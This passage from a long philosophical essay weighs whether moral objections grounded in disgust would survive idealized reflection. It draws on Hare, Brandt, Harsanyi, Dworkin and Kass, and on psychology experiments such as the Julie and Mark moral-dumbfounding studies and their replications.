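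In Hare's 1963 account, no argument could refute the fanatic. In his later theory, someone who keeps imposing an ideal when the preferences against it are stronger overall has made a mistake of fact or logic, has failed to imagine other people's position, or has stopped making moral judgments altogether, which Hare admits anyone is free to do. The later theory still allows that a fanatic whose desire really does outweigh everyone else's has made no mistake.

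### The siblings, worked through

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each sibling wants to stay with the other with strength 10, and that an outsider wants to separate them with strength 4. When the outsider imagines being each sibling in turn, he acquires two preferences of strength 10 against separation. These outweigh his own by 20 to 4, so he can't say that anyone ought to stop them. He may still live by his own ideal of family life, since Hare encourages people to pursue ideals that don't affect others. But for Hare, a fully considered judgment that the relationship is wrong includes a prescription that it should end, so an outsider who gives up the prescription also gives up the judgment and keeps only a distaste. This would remove the moral objection, whereas Forst's toleration leaves it in place.

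The result changes if other outsiders share the distaste. Six outsiders, each with a distaste of strength 4, total 24 against the siblings' 20. Each outsider could then conclude that the siblings ought to part, and so would the siblings if they reasoned as Hare recommends. Hare's confidence about the Nazis rested on the enormous suffering of their victims. His argument gives the least protection in cases like the siblings', where two people would lose much less and a potentially huge number of people mildly disapprove.

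Hare could avoid this by counting only what people want for their own lives, as Dworkin would. He sometimes speaks only of impartiality between interests. But he said the question of which preferences to include was unfinished business, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes his belief that a full account "would assign weight to all preferences", which would include preferences about the neighbours' sex lives. He was trying to derive his theory from the meanings of "ought" and "I", and neither meaning requires him to leave such preferences out.

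He has two other defences. He counts only the desires people would have if they were fully informed and unconfused, so an outsider's wish doesn't count if it depends on a mistaken fear for the siblings. And an archangel choosing principles for ordinary people might well choose one that leaves consenting adults alone, because allowing interference would invite endless meddling by people who overestimate their own insight. The second defence is plausible, but it depends on how societies work, not on the logic of "ought".

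### Does imagining a wish mean acquiring it?

On Hare's account, an outsider who imagines being the brother comes to want, as strongly as the brother does, that nobody should separate him from the sister if he is ever in the brother's position with the brother's feelings. This preference concerns only the hypothetical case, and Hare doesn't claim that the outsider will begin to desire his own sister.

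This is convincing for pain. A man who says he knows exactly what a burn feels like, and doesn't care whether anyone burns him, has probably not understood. It is harder to believe for other desires. Napoleon badly wanted to win at Waterloo, but a historian can know this without wanting him to win, even for the hypothetical case in which the historian himself is Napoleon. Hare replied that "I" is partly prescriptive, so anyone who says "if I were Napoleon" already sides, within that supposition, with Napoleon's wishes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this solution elegant and audacious, but questions whether a supposition that dictates one's attitude to it can describe a possible situation. It also notes that people act on many desires without ever feeling them, which makes it unclear what imagining those desires would involve.

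People also plan against desires they may have later. A recovering gambler may ask his friends to refuse him if he ever begs them for a loan. He asks because he can imagine the craving perfectly well. An outsider who regards love between siblings as a similar affliction might say, "If I ever fell in love with my sister, I would want someone to stop me." Hare requires him to set this wish aside and count only what he would want in that position. Since Hare counts the desires people would have without ignorance and confusion, he could add that a clear-headed gambler would be glad of the refusal, while clear-headed siblings would not be glad to be stopped. But then the case depends on what the siblings would want after reflection, and the outsider may have his own view about that.

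Hare can always say that someone who remains unmoved has not fully imagined the other person's situation. If acquiring the preference is part of what he means by full imagination, then no one with full imagination is a fanatic of the 1963 kind. But then no observation could count against the claim, and we couldn't use it to predict what a well-informed, imaginative person would do. A torturer may understand his victim's pain very well, and even grant that he would want it to stop if he were the victim. That thought restrains him only if he also cares whether he can justify what he does to everyone involved.

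### Why should an ideal have to compete?

Even if imagination works as Hare says, the fanatic can object to weighing everyone's preferences together. Thomas Nagel, reviewing *Moral Thinking* in the London Review of Books, argues that Hare tries to get too much morality out of the meanings of words. A libertarian who opposes taxing people to feed poor mothers and their children can consistently say that the tax would be wrong even if he were one of those mothers. A socialist can say that it would be right even if he were rich. Both judgments are universalizable, but the two people still disagree about how much liberty and equality matter. Hare would have them settle the question by finding out which system best satisfies people's preferences. Nagel thinks this method rests on the moral intuition that Henry Sidgwick placed at the foundation of utilitarianism, that nobody should prefer his own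 lesser good to another's greater good. He considers the intuition respectable, but someone who rejects it has not misused the word "ought".

The objection is strong because people who hold ideals rarely regard them as desires with a certain intensity. A woman who thinks servitude is wrong doesn't think the case against it gets stronger when she gets angrier. Bernard Williams made a related complaint about utilitarianism in general, saying it was absurd to demand that a man set aside his deepest projects when the calculation of utility goes against them. Hare answered that by this standard Christian humility and love of one's neighbour would also be absurd demands. His answer is fair up to a point, but many people admire humility about their own interests without thinking they should be equally humble about other people's freedom.

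### Liberators as fanatics

Hare's argument applies to everyone who wants to change how others live, including people who want to free them. Suppose twenty servants each want their freedom with strength 10, and four masters each want to keep the servants with strength 15. A liberator who imagines being a master acquires a strong wish to keep the servants, but the total is still 200 to 60 in favour of freedom, so in this example he passes the test.

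A defender of servitude can pass Hare's test if enough people benefit. Suppose three servants do the heavy work for a town of a thousand people. If each servant wants freedom with strength 10 and each resident values the convenience with strength 0.1, the residents' preferences outweigh the servants' by 100 to 30, and a liberator who presses on anyway is a fanatic in Hare's sense. Hare faced a version of this problem in "What Is Wrong with Slavery" (1979), where he imagined an island whose slaves live better than the free inhabitants of its miserable neighbour. He conceded that slavery could in theory be justified there, but he thought it wrong because actual human beings given that kind of power over others will nearly always abuse it.

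Real abolitionists seldom made their opposition to slavery conditional in this way. William Wilberforce told his critics in 1816 that if feeling for the sufferings of his fellow creatures made him a fanatic, he was an incurable one. Cassam (2021) discusses the political theorist Joel Olson's defence of the American abolitionist William Lloyd Garrison, whose followers demanded immediate and unconditional emancipation and accepted the name of fanatics. Olson regards their zealotry as a strategy rather than a defect of temperament, and as the only effective way to overturn slavery. Hare would presumably say that the abolitionists were right because the slaves' preferences outweighed the owners', but the abolitionists would probably have been unwilling to let the question depend on that comparison.

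Counting preferences also raises a problem about the servants themselves. In their introduction to *Utilitarianism and beyond*, Sen and Williams observe that people living under severe oppression may lack the courage to desire freedom, or may never have had the experience that would lead them to want it. Hare can reply that he counts what the servants would want if they were fully informed. But a paternalist who wants to part the siblings can also claim to count what the siblings would want if fully informed, so the outcome again depends on what one thinks full information would do.

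### Firth, Brandt and Harsanyi

Roderick Firth, in "Ethical Absolutism and the Ideal Observer" (1952), proposed that calling an act right means that any ideal observer would approve of it. Such an observer knows all the non-moral facts and can picture them all vividly at once. He is disinterested, dispassionate and consistent, but otherwise a normal human being. Firth used "disinterested" and "dispassionate" narrowly, to mean that the observer has no interests or emotions directed at particular individuals as such. This rules out favouritism, jealousy and personal hatred, so Yudkowsky's Fred could not keep his hatred of Steve as an ideal observer. But revulsion at sexual relationships between siblings in general is not directed at any particular individual, so an observer could keep it, and a normal human being might. Richard Brandt objected in 1955 that observers who met all of Firth's conditions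 could still react differently from one another. If they reacted differently to the siblings' relationship, it would be neither right nor wrong by Firth's definition.

In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Brandt proposes working on desires directly, through what he calls cognitive psychotherapy. A person repeatedly brings the relevant facts to mind, as vividly as possible and at the right moments, without pressure from praise, blame or authority. A desire is rational if it survives this treatment or would arise from it. The procedure resembles CEV's "knew more" clause, except that the person must dwell on the facts until they have had their effect. A man who learned his horror of sibling couples from frightening stories might lose it after enough exposure to accurate information. But Brandt admitted that some desires acquired early in life may be too deeply rooted to disappear,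 in which case his definition counts them as rational regardless of how they began.

Hare adopted a version of Brandt's test for deciding which of a person's desires count. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the worries that this test gives paternalists unlimited scope and that nobody can determine what a person would want with unlimited information.

The economist John Harsanyi, another contributor to *Utilitarianism and beyond*, uses idealized reflection to correct mistaken preferences but excludes malicious ones on separate grounds. He distinguishes a person's manifest preferences, which appear in behaviour and may rest on error or passing emotion, from the "true" preferences the person would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned as carefully as possible and were in a suitable state of mind. He thinks social decisions should follow true preferences, except those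 that come from sadism, envy, resentment, malice and the like. In his view, people's moral obligations to one another rest on general goodwill, and goodwill towards one person can't oblige anyone to help him hurt another. The malicious person remains a member of the moral community, but "not with his whole personality".

Harsanyi thus allows that malice might survive full information, and he excludes malicious preferences whether or not it would. Hare would count a sadist's desire in proportion to its strength and expects it to be outweighed, because the victim usually suffers more than the sadist enjoys, because sadists can find substitutes or treatment, and because letting them have their way has terrible side effects. Harsanyi's rule is safer for the victim, but it is unclear exactly which preferences it excludes. He cites an earlier attempt by the German philosopher Leonard Nelson to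 separate legitimate from illegitimate interests, and regrets that Nelson offered no clear criterion. Harsanyi's rule would exclude the preference of an outsider who despises the siblings, but apparently not that of one who sincerely wishes them well and wants to part them for their own good. It would count the servants' wish to be free, but not their resentment of their masters.

### An ideally coherent Caligula

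Allan Gibbard asked in 1999 whether consistency alone could rule out cruelty, and imagined an ideally coherent version of the Roman emperor Caligula whose only aim is to make other people suffer as much as possible. This Caligula has no false beliefs and no conflicting desires. He knows what his victims feel, which helps him make them suffer. Hare's argument doesn't work against him, because he doesn't need to say that anyone *ought* to suffer.

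Sharon Street, in "In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference" (2009), accepts that such a Caligula is possible and that, by his own standards, he has every reason to torture people. She argues that this seems absurd only because readers picture a human with one strange trait, whereas a fully coherent Caligula would be more like an alien. Her title refers to Derek Parfit's example of a man who doesn't care what pain he will suffer on future Tuesdays. "Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference" (2009) recounts Street's point that if the man's indifference ended at midnight, his earlier and later selves would be in conflict, with the earlier ones plotting to make the Tuesday self suffer.

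The Caligula example refutes the claim that facts and logic must remove every hostile desire. But it isn't evidence that many such desires would survive, because it leaves out everything that might compete with his cruelty. Most people who hate a group also love their children, want to be fair and would be ashamed to learn that they had ruined someone over a falsehood. Reflection can make those attachments compete with the hatred, as it did with Fred.

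### The Hopi and the birds

A real disagreement that persisted when both sides believed the same facts would be better evidence than an imaginary emperor. Brandt looked for one in his fieldwork among the Hopi of Arizona, which he published as *Hopi Ethics* (1954). He was testing an idea from the psychologist Karl Duncker, who had argued in 1939 that when societies seem to disagree about an act, they usually understand it differently and so are not judging the same thing.

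Brandt learned that Hopi children sometimes caught birds, tied them to strings and played with them so roughly that they seldom lived long. Hopi adults did not object. Brandt thought that most white Americans would, so he looked for a difference in belief that could explain this. The Hopi might have thought that animals feel no pain, or that animals are rewarded after death for their suffering. He found no sign of either belief. If anything, the Hopi thought of animals as closer to human beings than his American readers did. Brandt tentatively concluded that he had found a basic difference in attitude.

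Michele Moody-Adams challenged this reading in *Fieldwork in Familiar Places* (1997). She argued that an observer can hardly establish that two groups understand a practice in the same way, because its meaning for them depends on many other beliefs. She also argued that the statements of some informants don't settle what a whole culture thinks. It is also unclear how different the Americans were. Many of them fished for sport and let their sons shoot birds, and they might have said little about it if an anthropologist had asked. Brandt ruled out two factual explanations but could not rule out all of them, and no one in the study had undergone anything like his cognitive psychotherapy. The case shows a difference in attitude that no obvious fact explains, but we don't know whether that difference would survive reflection.

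### How much moral disagreement is about facts?

Many people who write about political hostility believe that most conflicts of value are really conflicts about facts, and there are good reasons to think so. A missionary who wants to save people from hell would lose that motive if he learned that hell doesn't exist, and some inquisitors may have burned heretics out of the same fear for souls. People who interfere with others usually cite harm to children, to public order or to the people they interfere with, and such claims are at least partly factual.

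*Moral Thinking* contains the extreme version, that every disagreement between people who are really making moral judgments is ultimately about facts or logic. This depends on the method of weighing that Nagel disputes. J. J. C. Smart, though also a utilitarian, was more cautious, and allowed in *Utilitarianism for and against* that there might be "clear-headed disagreement about ultimate moral preferences".

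The moderate version is harder to assess, because nobody has observed two groups with the same complete and correct beliefs. Brandt's difficulties with a single practice in a single community suggest how hard it would be to find such groups. The assessment also depends on which beliefs count as factual. "God forbids it" is factual in form, and so is "it damages the family", but deciding what counts as damage may require a value judgment. Experiments on persuasion can show how much real people change their views when given some facts, but not how they would respond if they knew all of them. A philosopher who imagines a fully informed person still has to choose how that person takes the facts in.

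Disagreements about how much weight to give each value are the most likely to remain. Most people care about both loyalty and fairness, or about both family roles and sexual freedom, but differ in how much. An outsider who learned more about the siblings would understand what is at stake for each value, but not how to rank them. The factual theory therefore seems more promising for objections that cite a victim than for objections to a practice that everyone involved has chosen.

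The disagreements that remained might not be between the groups that are hostile to each other today. Two friends who vote alike and agree on all the facts can still disagree about whether there is any value in bringing additional happy people into existence, and years of argument may not change either friend's mind. A persecutor whose cruelty rested entirely on false beliefs could, after correcting them, have fewer basic disagreements with his victims than those friends have with each other.

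## Whether objections based on disgust would last

In the illustrative calculation, the outsider leaves the siblings alone only if his disgust falls to about a third of its original strength. Better information may not reduce it that much, since a person can be disgusted by a practice he knows is harmless. For the objection to fade, he would have to stop feeling disgusted or stop treating his disgust as a reason to object. Lawyers and philosophers disagree about whether he should do either, and psychologists have run experiments on whether people do.

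### Devlin, Hart and Dworkin

In 1957 John Wolfenden's committee advised the British government to stop prosecuting men for having sex with each other in private, because private morality was not the law's business. The judge Patrick Devlin replied two years later in a lecture, "The Enforcement of Morals", arguing that a shared morality holds a society together, so a society may defend that morality by law, much as it defends itself against treason. He said lawmakers should identify this morality by consulting the "reasonable man", the sort of person who might sit on a jury. Devlin thought it was not enough that most people disliked a practice, but if their disgust was deep and nobody had manufactured it, he took it as a good sign that the practice had reached the limits of toleration.

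Devlin did ask for some reflection. He wanted people to look at homosexuality "calmly and dispassionately" and see whether they still thought it an abominable vice, but he did not ask them to explain why they thought so.

H. L. A. Hart answered Patrick Devlin in "Immorality and Treason" (1959) and at length in *Law, Liberty, and Morality* (1963). Hart knew of no evidence that societies fall apart when adults break sexual norms in private, and he compared the idea to the emperor Justinian's belief that homosexuality caused earthquakes. He wanted lawmakers to ask whether widespread disgust at a practice came from ignorance, superstition or misunderstanding, and whether the public understood how much misery and blackmail the criminal law was causing. Hart was in effect asking for idealized reflection before legislation. He also objected to protecting people from the distress of merely knowing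 that others are doing something they think wrong, because people would then be free to do only what nobody seriously minded.

Dworkin's reply, "Lord Devlin and the Enforcement of Morals" (1966), came eleven years before he wrote about external preferences. He was willing to let a community's morality count in lawmaking, but he denied that Devlin's juryman had shown that he had a moral position at all. Suppose the juryman says that homosexuality is immoral, and someone asks him why. Dworkin ruled out four kinds of answer:

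- Prejudice: he looks down on homosexuals for something that makes nobody morally worse, such as seeming unmanly.
- Bare emotion: he says they make him sick. A moral view may explain why a person feels sick, but the feeling can't stand in for the view.
- Rationalization: he relies on a claim of fact that is false, and that he would never accept on such thin evidence about anything else.
- Parroting: he repeats that everybody knows it is a sin.

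Any reason an outsider has left for objecting to the siblings' relationship must be sincere, and he must be willing to apply it to other cases. An outsider who says only that the siblings disgust him fails these tests. Someone who cites the danger to their children but doesn't object to unrelated couples who run the same risk also fails. The nine dissenters on the German Ethics Council, who argued from the importance of distinct family roles, would pass.

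The tests are less demanding than they look, because Dworkin accepted that some moral positions may be axioms with no further reason behind them. So someone who sincerely believes incest is wrong in itself may use the same words as someone who is only disgusted by it. An interviewer would struggle to tell which of these views a person held, and the person might too.

### Can repugnance be wise?

In "The Wisdom of Repugnance" (1997), Leon Kass, an American physician and bioethicist, defended people who feel disgust but can't explain why. Scottish scientists had just cloned a sheep, and Kass wanted a ban on cloning people. He conceded that revulsion is not an argument, and that people now calmly accept some things that once revolted them. But in crucial cases, he wrote, repugnance is "the emotional expression of deep wisdom", which reason cannot fully put into words. His examples were incest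 between father and daughter, sex with animals and eating human flesh, and he asked whether people's horror at these becomes suspect because they can't fully justify it. He distrusted people who tried to explain the horror of incest by genetic risk alone.

Kass is right that people often know more than they can say, as when a native speaker hears that a sentence is ungrammatical but can't state the rule. But his lead example is father-daughter incest, and a daughter is in her father's power, so there is an obvious possible victim and nobody needs repugnance to object. Where there is no victim, the objection would have to rest on repugnance alone, and repugnance has been a poor guide in such cases, since many white Americans once felt the same horror at interracial marriage. Kass says that repugnance is wise in crucial cases but gives no way to recognize those cases beforehand.

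Martha Nussbaum argued in *Hiding from Humanity* (2004) that disgust is a worse guide to law than other emotions. An angry person thinks somebody has done wrongful damage, which other people can check, whereas a disgusted person thinks something will contaminate him. Nussbaum traced this thought to people's discomfort at being animals that decay and die, and described how societies have eased the discomfort by projecting it onto Jews, women, homosexuals and members of low castes. She would let the law consider disgust at a nuisance such as a stench, but would not let it forbid what consenting adults do in private because others find it disgusting.

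Daniel Kelly similarly concluded from evolutionary psychology in *Yuck!* (2011) that the disgust people feel at a practice should carry no weight in deciding whether it is wrong. In his account, disgust combines defences against poisonous food and infection. People feel it too easily because leaving a good meal does less harm than eating a contaminated one. Human groups later attached it to their social rules and to the habits of outsiders.

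Alexandra Plakias and Victor Kumar partly defended disgust. In "The Good and the Gross" (2013), Plakias argued that bad behaviour really can be contagious because people copy one another, so disgust, which makes people keep their distance, may be a fitting response to it. In "Foul Behavior" (2017), Kumar argued that disgust fits cheating, dishonesty and exploitation, which pollute social life by destroying trust.

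These defences of disgust support the objection to hereditary servitude more than the objection to the siblings. On Kumar's view, disgust would be fitting toward masters who live off hereditary servants, but not toward siblings who deceive and exploit nobody. Plakias's argument could apply to the siblings if their example would spread and if its spreading would be bad. The first condition is a question of fact, but the second brings back the original disagreement, because copying a harmless practice does no harm.

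### The debunking argument and how far it reaches

Critics of disgust usually combine its history with a claim about evidence:

1. Disgust evolved to keep people away from poison and infection, and it errs on the side of caution.
2. Cultures attached it to practices that had nothing to do with either, including the customs of their rivals.
3. Whether a practice disgusts someone therefore depends on what it resembles and on how that person grew up, and not on whether it is wrong.
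4. A feeling that would be there whether or not the practice was wrong is no evidence that it is wrong.
5. Someone who understood all this would give up any objection that rested on disgust alone.

Debra Lieberman and colleagues (2003) found some support for step 3 in the case of incest. The longer people had lived with a sibling of the opposite sex while growing up, the more severely they judged incest between siblings they didn't know. How long someone lived with their own sibling can hardly affect whether those strangers do wrong. Edward Royzman and colleagues have disputed this line of research.

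Plakias and Kumar deny step 3 for some kinds of disgust. Step 5 has a different weakness, because the argument works only against an outsider who treats his disgust as a sign of something else, such as danger or corruption. An outsider who values purity for its own sake may not mind learning where he got that value.

Slate Star Codex's *Value Differences As Differently Crystallized Metaphysical Heuristics* (2018) suggests how someone comes to hold such a value. Scott Alexander, who wrote the blog, describes four levels, using sexual purity as one of his examples. The first is an explicit model of a real danger. Before antibiotics, about a tenth of city-dwellers had syphilis, which killed up to a fifth of those who caught it. Few people could have built such a model, but they could feel disgust at someone who slept around. They then explained the feeling by an essence, "purity", that some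 people have and others have lost. Finally, they valued purity in itself, so promiscuity seemed wrong even with condoms and good medicine. Alexander thinks many differences in values arise because people stop at different levels.

He also points out that one can tell the same story about compassion. Helping others brought our ancestors allies and status, so they came to feel horror at suffering. Some of their descendants now believe that the highest good is to reduce suffering, even that of strangers and wild animals who will never return the favour. A character in Alexander's post wants criminals to suffer even when their suffering deters nobody. When another character calls this the misfiring of an obsolete instinct, the first replies that the same is true of the wish to preserve Yellowstone, since a love of green landscapes once led people to food and they no longer need it for that.

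If a humble origin discredits an emotion, it also weakens the objection to servitude, which depends on compassion and on anger at unfairness. Nussbaum's contrast gives a partial answer. Someone who pities the servants can ask them whether they want to leave, and they will still want to leave on days when he feels no pity. The objection therefore has support besides the feeling that first prompted it. An outsider disgusted by the siblings has nothing comparable to check. But this answer assumes that what the servants want matters morally, and nobody can derive that from the facts about them. Alexander's character could accept every fact about suffering and still ask why suffering should matter more than purity or what people deserve.

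The debunking argument therefore gives people a good reason to distrust disgust if they already think that an act is wrong only when it has a victim, as many do. It gives much less reason to people who think victimless acts can be wrong, and a survey of 360 people in Brazil and the United States suggests that a great many people think this.

### Harmless offences in three cities

For *Affect, Culture, and Morality, or Is It Wrong to Eat Your Dog?* (1993), Haidt, Koller and Dias interviewed people in Recife, a poor city in north-eastern Brazil; Porto Alegre, in the richer south; and Philadelphia. In each city they interviewed 30 adults and 30 children of high social status, and the same numbers of low status. The high-status adults were university students. The interviewers told stories about acts chosen to offend without hurting anyone. A woman cuts up her old national flag to clean the bathroom,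 a son breaks a deathbed promise to visit his mother's grave, a family eats its dog after a car has killed it, and a brother and sister kiss passionately when nobody is around. The adults also heard about a man who has sex with a dead chicken before cooking it.

After each story the interviewers asked participants whether anyone was hurt, whether seeing the act would bother them, and whether someone should stop or punish the person. They then described a foreign country where people often did the same thing, and another where nobody did, and asked whether either custom was wrong. That last question is close to a question about distant ways of life. The interviewers first explained to the children that some differences in custom are harmless, such as differences in food, but that some countries have bad customs, such as slavery.

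The table gives the percentage of adults who condemned the kissing siblings, and the average for all five stories.

| Adults | Siblings: stop or punish | Siblings: wrong abroad | Five stories: stop or punish | Five stories: wrong abroad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recife, low status | 68 | 67 | 63 | 70 |
| Recife, students | 53 | 20 | 35 | 26 |
| Porto Alegre, low status | 70 | 53 | 57 | 64 |
| Porto Alegre, students | 50 | 33 | 34 | 29 |
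| Philadelphia, low status | 87 | 80 | 63 | 63 |
| Philadelphia, students | 57 | 17 | 19 | 14 |

Social class divided people more than nationality did. The Philadelphia students had more in common with Brazilian students than with their poorer neighbours. The students were also much more willing to stop the siblings in the story than to condemn a foreign country where siblings kiss. Of those in Philadelphia, 57% would have stopped or punished the pair, but only 17% thought the foreign custom was wrong. Among low-status adults in Recife, the two figures were almost the same.

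Beliefs about harm do not explain the gap between the classes. When Haidt and colleagues counted only the answers of people who said an act was harmless but would bother them, the gap remained, and in Philadelphia it widened. People generally believed that nobody was hurt, except in the story about the siblings, where most adults named a possible victim, usually the siblings themselves or the parents who might find out. That story gives no ages, and some people may have pictured children.

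The permissive students felt at least as much disgust as the others. Averaged over the stories, 65% of the Philadelphia students said that seeing the act would bother them, more than in any of the Brazilian groups, but they were the least willing to interfere. They seem to have felt the disgust without treating it as a reason to object. In the groups that condemned the acts, whether people said an act would bother them predicted their verdict better than whether they thought it hurt anyone, while in the permissive groups perceived harm was the better predictor.

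The survey doesn't clearly show that reflection takes away the authority of disgust, because something other than study and discussion may explain the students' views. The students were also richer than their neighbours. In Recife and Philadelphia the two groups differed in race or ancestry, and in Philadelphia they also differed in religion. Haidt and colleagues mention signs that students' morality broadens again after they leave university. If so, their narrower morality at university looks more like a local custom than the result of reflection.

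### Julie and Mark

The best-known experiment on disgust and reasons uses a story much like the siblings' case. Julie and Mark, a brother and sister at college, decide to make love once, for the experience, while travelling in France. They use two kinds of contraception, enjoy it, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. Björklund, Haidt and Murphy (2000), in *Moral dumbfounding*, had an interviewer tell this story to 31 students at the University of Virginia and argue with anyone who condemned the pair. The interviewer pointed to the contraception when a student mentioned birth defects, and replied that neither sibling had been hurt when a student said they would be.

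At the start, 20% of the students said that what Julie and Mark did was acceptable, and by the end 32% did. Most of the others kept their verdict even after running out of reasons, and some said they couldn't explain it but just knew it was wrong. Haidt called this moral dumbfounding. He concluded that a flash of revulsion produces the judgment and that people mostly use reasoning afterwards to defend it. If he is right, an outsider could lose every argument about the siblings and still object as strongly as before.

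Psychologists relied a good deal on the study of those 31 students. In 2018, the doctoral thesis *Moral Dumbfounding and Moral Judgement* still described the direct evidence for dumbfounding as limited to that study.

Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015), in *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, suspected that the students had never believed the story. They first asked 24 students to rate how believable its details were, from 0 to 100. These students found it easy to believe that the pair would keep the secret (83), but hard to believe that their relationship would be unharmed (25) or that nobody close to them would suffer (20).

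Next they repeated the interview with 28 students, of whom 21 disapproved. Nineteen of these heard the argument that no harm had occurred or would occur, and none changed their mind. The average number of reasons they gave fell from about two to 0.3, and 15 of the 21 chose the statement that they had no strong reason but just felt it was wrong. When the interviewers then asked whether the students could actually believe that no harm would follow, all 21 said they could not, although their earlier answers had looked like a typical case of dumbfounding. Most of those who had dropped their reasons said they had felt pressed to do so or had assumed they had to answer as though the story were true.

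A third study followed 53 students over a semester. Royzman and colleagues looked for students who accepted that Julie and Mark had done no harm and who also thought that breaking a moral norm is wrong only when somebody gets hurt. Fourteen students held both views, which left them no reason to object, and 10 of them had already said that the act was acceptable. When the other four were interviewed, one withdrew her verdict, one gave up the principle, and one explained that he had only been reporting what society thinks. The fourth kept his verdict but could not defend it, which made him the only one of the 53 students who was dumbfounded in the strict sense.

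These figures suggest that the objection depends heavily on beliefs about harm. Of the 14 students who held both views, 71% accepted the act, compared with about 18% of the other 39. Disgust did not predict the verdict once the researchers took account of whether a student thought the relationship would suffer. Stanley and colleagues (2019), in *A Reason-Based Explanation for Moral Dumbfounding*, likewise found that many people's judgments of such taboo acts varied with how likely they thought harm was.

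But a correlation does not show which came first. Students who already felt relaxed about Julie and Mark may have found it easier to believe in their happy ending. Royzman and colleagues allow that some students may have inferred harm because they already thought the act was wrong, though they think the resulting beliefs were sincere. In "Reasons or Rationalizations" (2020), Cillian McHugh and colleagues also objected that ticking a reason on a questionnaire doesn't show that a person's judgment rests on it. They excluded from their analysis only the people who also gave the reason unprompted or applied it consistently to other cases. Few people did all of that, and dumbfounding reappeared.

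Uhlmann and Zhu add that people less often struggle to explain their judgment when they judge the person rather than the act. Someone who cannot say what was wrong with having sex with a dead chicken may be able to say a lot about the character of a man who would do it. An objection to the siblings might therefore survive as a judgment of their character. That would matter to the siblings if they met the outsider, but it is a weak reason for stopping anyone.

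### Time, arguments and detachment

Paxton, Ungar and Greene, in *Reflection and reasoning in moral judgment* (2012), gave people either a strong or a weak argument defending Julie and Mark's incest. The strong one was a debunking argument: disgust at incest evolved because inbreeding produced unhealthy children, and Julie and Mark used contraception, so the disgust is no reason to condemn them. The weak one was that their lovemaking put more love into the world. Some of the 142 participants, from a pool at Harvard, answered at once, and others first had two minutes to think. The strong argument persuaded people more than the weak one, but only if they had the two minutes.

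This result, which suggested that reflection softens objections based on disgust, has not held up. In *Reflektování a usuzování v morálním rozhodování*, Herec, Sýkora and colleagues describe a preregistered replication with 347 students in Brno, who read the story on their phones after lectures. The students rated what Julie and Mark did from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 7 (completely acceptable). With no time to think, the average rating was 2.37 after the weak argument and 2.52 after the strong one. With two minutes to think, the averages were 2.23 and 2.37. In both cases, ratings were about 0.15 of a point higher after the strong argument, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. About a third of the students chose the lowest rating.

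*Reflection and Reasoning in Moral Judgment: Two Preregistered Replications* (2022) added a second repetition, with 717 students. This time the strong argument had a very small effect, but having time to think still made no difference. Herec and colleagues suggest that the Harvard group was more liberal, since its members found the act much more acceptable to begin with. The 2012 paper also contained an experiment in which people who had just worked through reflective puzzles gave more utilitarian answers to moral dilemmas. FORRT's *Reflection and Reasoning in Moral Judgment*, an entry in a database of replications, records a failure to repeat that result too.

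Spending two minutes with one paragraph is a poor substitute for the years of thought that Yudkowsky imagines. The replications show that a single debunking argument hardly sways most people, but they provide little evidence about what a person would think after meeting many such couples, or after having every fear about them answered.

Differences between people may reveal more about long habits of thought. Royzman, Landy and Goodwin (2014), in *Are good reasoners more incest-friendly?*, used the Cognitive Reflection Test, three puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer. In one, a bat and ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. People who don't stop to check say that the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. The researchers asked 572 American adults about a brother and sister, both college students, who kiss passionately in secret, a man who wears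 pyjamas to the office, and a student who sells fake concert tickets. Then they asked whether each act would still be wrong in a country where everyone had agreed that it was fine.

Even in such a country, 84% thought the ticket fraud wrong, 64% the siblings' kissing and 20% the pyjamas. People who solved more puzzles were less likely to condemn the kissing and the pyjamas there, but just as likely to condemn the fraud. Each correct answer was associated with about 26% lower odds of condemning the kissing, after allowing for age, sex, politics and attention to bodily feelings. If someone who solved none had a 70% chance of condemning it, a similar person who solved all three would have about a 49% chance. A smaller study of 126 people found a stronger link, which remained after allowing for education and conservative views on sex.

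This is the most encouraging evidence for the view that reflection is selective. Liberals were less likely than conservatives to condemn each of the acts, including the fraud, whereas more reflective people were more lenient only about acts without an obvious victim. But the relation between reflection and leniency is modest, and by this estimate about half of the best puzzle-solvers would still condemn the siblings in a country that accepts them. The researchers also compared different people at one moment, so they didn't test whether anyone's judgments would change after becoming more reflective.

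"Liberating Reason from the Passions" (2012), by Matthew Feinberg and colleagues, reports three studies of reappraisal, which means thinking about an upsetting situation in a way that makes it less upsetting, as a surgeon does when he looks at an open wound as a problem to solve. People who habitually reappraise were less likely to condemn disgusting but harmless acts, and so were people instructed to do it. Reappraisal resembles Brandt's cognitive psychotherapy, though it changes the feeling without supplying new facts. A critic like Kass could answer that calming their disgust keeps people from learning from it, and that a torturer could use the same method to get over his pity. The studies show that moral judgment depends partly on the feeling, but they leave open whether the calmer judgment is better.

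Reflection can also make people attend more closely to rules. In *Reflective reasoning enhances norm sensitivity in moral dilemmas*, Kara-Yakoubian (2025) reported a study in which people who thought about the reasons for their choices became more sensitive to moral norms, but no more sensitive to consequences. The study concerned moral dilemmas, not disgusting acts, but "brothers and sisters don't do that" is also a norm, and someone who thinks hard about his reasons may return to it with more conviction.

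### How much does disgust contribute?

Both Kass and his critics assume that disgust is a major cause of objections like these. Several experiments in the 2000s seemed to confirm this. Participants judged wrongdoing more harshly when they sat at a filthy desk or had just tasted something foul, although neither had anything to do with the act they were judging.

Landy and Goodwin (2015), in *Does Incidental Disgust Amplify Moral Judgment?*, collected 50 such studies, published and unpublished. On average, disgust made judgments harsher by 0.11 standard deviations, a very small effect. The effect disappeared when they corrected for the tendency of journals to publish positive results. It had looked strongest in studies that used tastes and smells, so Eric Ghelfi and colleagues (2020) repeated one of those in 11 laboratories with 1,137 people. In the original, 57 people drank something bitter,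 something sweet or water and then judged six acts, among them bribery, shoplifting, sex between second cousins and eating one's dead dog. Those given the bitter drink judged the acts more harshly. The repeat found almost no effect. Royzman and colleagues had also shown some of their participants disgusting pictures, or made them taste something revolting, and it changed none of their judgments.

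So a bitter taste does not make people judge others more harshly. These experiments provide less evidence about the disgust that an act itself arouses, since someone revolted by the thought of Julie and Mark may judge them harshly for that reason even if a bitter drink would have made no difference. But they do weaken the view that people judge acts by how disgusted they feel. Together with the doubts Royzman's students had that Julie and Mark came to no harm, they suggest that disgust contributes less to the objection than both sides supposed.

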